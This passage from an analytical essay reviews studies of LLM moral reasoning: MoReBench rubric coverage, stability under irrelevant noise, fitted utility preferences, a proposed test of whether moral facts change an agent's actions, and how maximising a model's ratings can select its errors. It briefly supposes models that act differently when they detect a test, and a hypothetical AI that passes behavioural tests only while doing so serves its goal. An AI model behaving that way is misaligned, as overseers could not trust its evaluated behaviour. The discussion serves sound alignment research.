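| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The differences behind what the study calls a striking reversal are modest. Two models went from better than lay people to worse, but no model was clearly worse at giving reasons or drawing conclusions, even on the new cases. The lay answers also had an advantage in both experiments, because the researchers picked the best of several lay answers for each case but used each model's first attempt.

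The cause of the drop is also uncertain. Unlike the first set of cases, the second was new, contained irrelevant details and had no loaded words, and most of its assessors were British instead of North American. Any of these differences could have contributed. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than lay people on any question. Perhaps everyday cases don't require training in philosophy, but it may also be that untrained assessors can't recognise a better analysis.

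All six models are old by now. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, tested newer ones and reached a much more favourable conclusion. They re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark in which philosophers wrote a rubric for each moral dilemma, that is, a list of 10 to 30 points that a good analysis should cover. An AI judge checks which points a model's answer makes, and strong models had scored only about 60–75%. Zhu and Lazar suspected that the task was unfair, because the philosophers had listed everything that might matter while the models had written an ordinary answer. So they asked models to write rubrics too, for 100 of the dilemmas, and measured how much of the philosophers' rubrics these covered:

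| Model | Ordinary answer | Model's own rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |

This shows fairly well that a missing point in an ordinary answer doesn't mean the model was unable to think of it. But the last two rows make the optimistic reading harder to accept, because both models are small and old, yet covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Either knowing what matters morally is so easy that a small model manages it, or a long list of general moral points will match most of any rubric. To help decide between these explanations, an assessor could score a rubric that a model wrote without seeing the dilemma, or one it wrote for a different dilemma. If such a rubric scored 80, a score of 89 would be much less impressive than it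 looks.

The models' rubrics also contained points that the philosophers had missed. In 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points found only in a model's rubric and 2,542 found only in the philosophers', summed over 11 models. Most of the models' lead came from advice on how to think, such as framing the dilemma in a balanced way or admitting uncertainty. For points about consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles, the totals were 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the philosophers. The philosophers more often mentioned effects on careers, relationships and institutions, while the models more often mentioned deception, dignity and shame.

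Finally, Zhu and Lazar examined the philosophers' wording. Under MoReBench's own instructions, a point should be general enough for most good answers to include it. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the points broke this rule and rewrote them, with Gemini 3.1 Pro checking the changes. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original points seem unreasonable because they combined several demands, but having models rewrite a test for models is a questionable way to measure their ability. After the rewrite, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the new version hardly distinguishes strong models from weak ones.

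The scores are good evidence that models can list most of the considerations philosophers would raise about a well-described dilemma. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their results don't settle whether the models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

### Stability under changes that shouldn't matter

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, July 2026) tested models on noisy cases again, but without human assessors or AI judges. Its premise was that a model which picks out the morally relevant features of a case should pick out the same ones when irrelevant material surrounds it. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues generated 1,000 cases, asked eight recent models to list the relevant features of each, and then repeated the question with one of several kinds of noise, including short emotional stories placed before the case, irrelevant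 details added to it, and an unrelated chat history.

To compare two lists, the researchers used a separate language model to turn each feature into a vector, so that features with similar meanings get similar vectors. They scored each feature by its similarity to the closest feature on the other list, then averaged the scores. They set a floor for this average by comparing lists from unrelated cases. The floors ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 across models, while the average similarity between noisy and clean lists was 0.80 to 0.86. The number of features often changed, but their content apparently stayed much the same. A model with only half a billion parameters scored at or below its floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect failures.

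These numbers would be easier to interpret with a ceiling, meaning the similarity between a model's two lists when it answers the same clean case twice, since those lists won't match perfectly either. For Nemotron 3 Super, the least stable model, the similarity was about 0.80 and the floor was 0.63. With a ceiling of 0.82, the normalised score would be (0.80 − 0.63) / (0.82 − 0.63) ≈ 0.89, and noise would have made little difference. With a ceiling of 0.95, the score would be about 0.53.

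The 2026 cases may also be easier than the noisy ones from 2025. The 2025 experiment removed morally loaded words. For the 2026 experiment, Kilov and colleagues favoured cases that scored highest on a dictionary of moral language, because these were the clearest examples. A model that mostly reacts to words like "betrayed" would find the same features with or without a paragraph about the weather. The best protection against this is a condition that added details that would matter morally in other circumstances but not in these.

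Stability alone is not enough, because a model that gave the same bland list for every version of a case would look perfectly stable, as the study acknowledges. An assessor also needs to change one relevant fact, such as whether the injured person had agreed to the risk, and check that the list changes accordingly. Researchers did this for the car-wash questions by removing the hidden constraint, and the same design would work here.

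Even a correct and stable list of features doesn't guarantee a stable verdict, and the verdict matters more to someone relying on the advice. The emotional stories came from an earlier study by Shaw and colleagues, who found that they could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The two results are compatible if the stories change how much weight a model gives to each feature but not which features are on the list.

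### Coherent preferences and unstable answers

Another way to look for values is to ask a model to choose. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave models many pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a utility, a single number for how much the model favours each outcome, using a formula that allows for noisy choices:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²) )

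Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. The formula fitted larger models' preferences better, and those preferences had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Linear probes could predict the utilities from the activations of larger models, so the preferences don't seem to be just an accident of sampling.

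Coherence is easy to overrate, though. Someone who decided each pair by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in only a quarter of all triples, so random choices would score 75% on this kind of test. A program that always preferred the outcome with the longer description would never produce a cycle. The absence of cycles shows that the outcomes are ranked consistently, but the basis for the ranking need not be a moral consideration or a human value. Mazeika and colleagues found that some models' choices implied that people's lives were worth more in some countries than in others, a view that most people would reject, as the models presumably would if asked directly.

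In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan and colleagues examined surveys of models' cultural values and found that models' answers changed considerably with the format of the question. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues poorly predicted its agreement on others, and telling a model to answer from a particular culture's point of view had erratic effects.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A model can rank outcomes consistently within one format but differently in another. Averaging over many choices also removes noise that would show in a single survey answer. An assessor could test for a common set of values by fitting the utilities separately in several formats and checking how well they agree. If they disagree, the utilities describe how the model responds to a particular format, not a common set of values.

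The probes also need a text-only baseline, because outcomes that mention deaths or sums of money differ in wording as well as in value. To show that the model uses the utilities, researchers would have to edit its activations to lower the utility it encodes for one outcome, and find that the model then chose that outcome less often in more than one format.

### Whether the considerations move the model

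All of this evidence comes from asking a model for a list, an analysis or a choice between descriptions. A test of motivation is different because the moral consideration has to come up while the model is working on another task.

Suppose a company has an AI agent choose between two suppliers and tells it to keep costs down. An inspection report in the agent's documents says that the cheaper supplier locks its fire exits. The assessor runs three versions of the task. The first includes this report, the second replaces it with an equally long report about the cheaper supplier's parking, and the third attaches the fire-exit report to the more expensive supplier. If the agent chooses the more expensive supplier, or at least alerts someone, only in the first version, the danger affected what it did. The assessor then asks the same model whether it is acceptable to buy from a firm that locks its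 fire exits. If the model answers no but bought from that firm without comment, it has the relevant knowledge but didn't act on it during the task.

Behaviour in such a test isn't conclusive by itself, especially because models may behave differently when they detect a test. Editing the model's internal states can also help here. If researchers found a state that represented danger to people, and weakening it made the agent buy from the cheaper supplier, they would have evidence that the state influences the agent's actions as well as its essays.

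Some people will say that this still isn't caring, because caring involves feelings or a commitment that no edit could reveal. For alignment, the functional question of what drives the model's behaviour seems more urgent. It is also the question on which Bensinger's pi-calculating AI is hardest to rule out, because that AI would pass every behavioural test for as long as passing served its goal. Editing the AI could in principle expose this, if reducing its expectation of reward changed its behaviour more than reducing its estimate of the harm did.

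### Why good judgement may fail as a target

Even if the answers to all these questions were favourable, and a model had an accurate and general representation of what people value, Barnett's proposal would demand more of that representation than writing good advice does. The proposal was to use a model's ratings as the function for another system to maximise.

When a chatbot writes advice, it produces something typical of good advice, and its judgement mostly has to work on ordinary cases. A system that maximises a rating instead searches many possibilities for the one with the highest score. If a few strange possibilities are rated far too highly, the search will tend to find them. Similarly, a network may recognise faces reliably in photographs, but the picture it scores highest of all possible pictures may not look like a face to anyone.

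A small calculation shows how fast this can go wrong. Say that a model rates 99% of options sensibly, but wrongly places the other 1% above every good option. If each option has the same chance of being an error, independently of the rest, the probability that the top-rated of n options is an error is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

because the choice is safe only if none of the n options is an error. The last column repeats the calculation for a model that is wrong about one option in 10,000.

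| Options searched | 1% errors | 0.01% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The first model would be 99% accurate on randomly chosen options, but it would almost certainly choose a bad option if it had 1,000 to choose from.

The independence assumption probably makes the table too pessimistic for some searches, because errors are likely to be related. A model that misjudges one plan involving a subtle form of manipulation, for example, will probably misjudge similar plans. If 1,000 options fell into ten groups of 100, and the model judged each group either all correctly or all wrongly, the risk would be about 10% instead of over 99.9%. But a group of related errors would also recur in later searches, and a system that learned from the model's ratings could come to specialise in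 them. The assumption that every error outranks every good option is also pessimistic. Many real errors would be smaller and would do little harm even if the system chose them.

Better models and additional checks can lower the error rate. The last column could describe a better model, or the original one with a second checker that catches 99% of its errors. Barnett expected most of GPT-4's remaining mistakes to disappear in later models, and models have improved a lot since then. How much a second checker helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes. If it learned from the same text and the same raters, it might miss half of the first model's errors, and the risk with 1,000 options would still be over 99%. Human checkers have a related weakness, because a bad option can outrank all the good ones by looking good to people.

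The system could also search less hard. If it chose at random from the top 100 of 1,000 options, and the 1,000 included about ten errors, all in the top 100, it would pick an error about 10% of the time. It would also usually miss the best option, but that may be acceptable. Yudkowsky said he would rather see an AI's values include things like this general kind of "soft optimization" and accepting correction from people than a model's picture of ordinary morality. He doubted that models could learn such concepts from human text, since the concepts play little part in everyday life. Another commenter replied that people do write about them, so they are in the training data.
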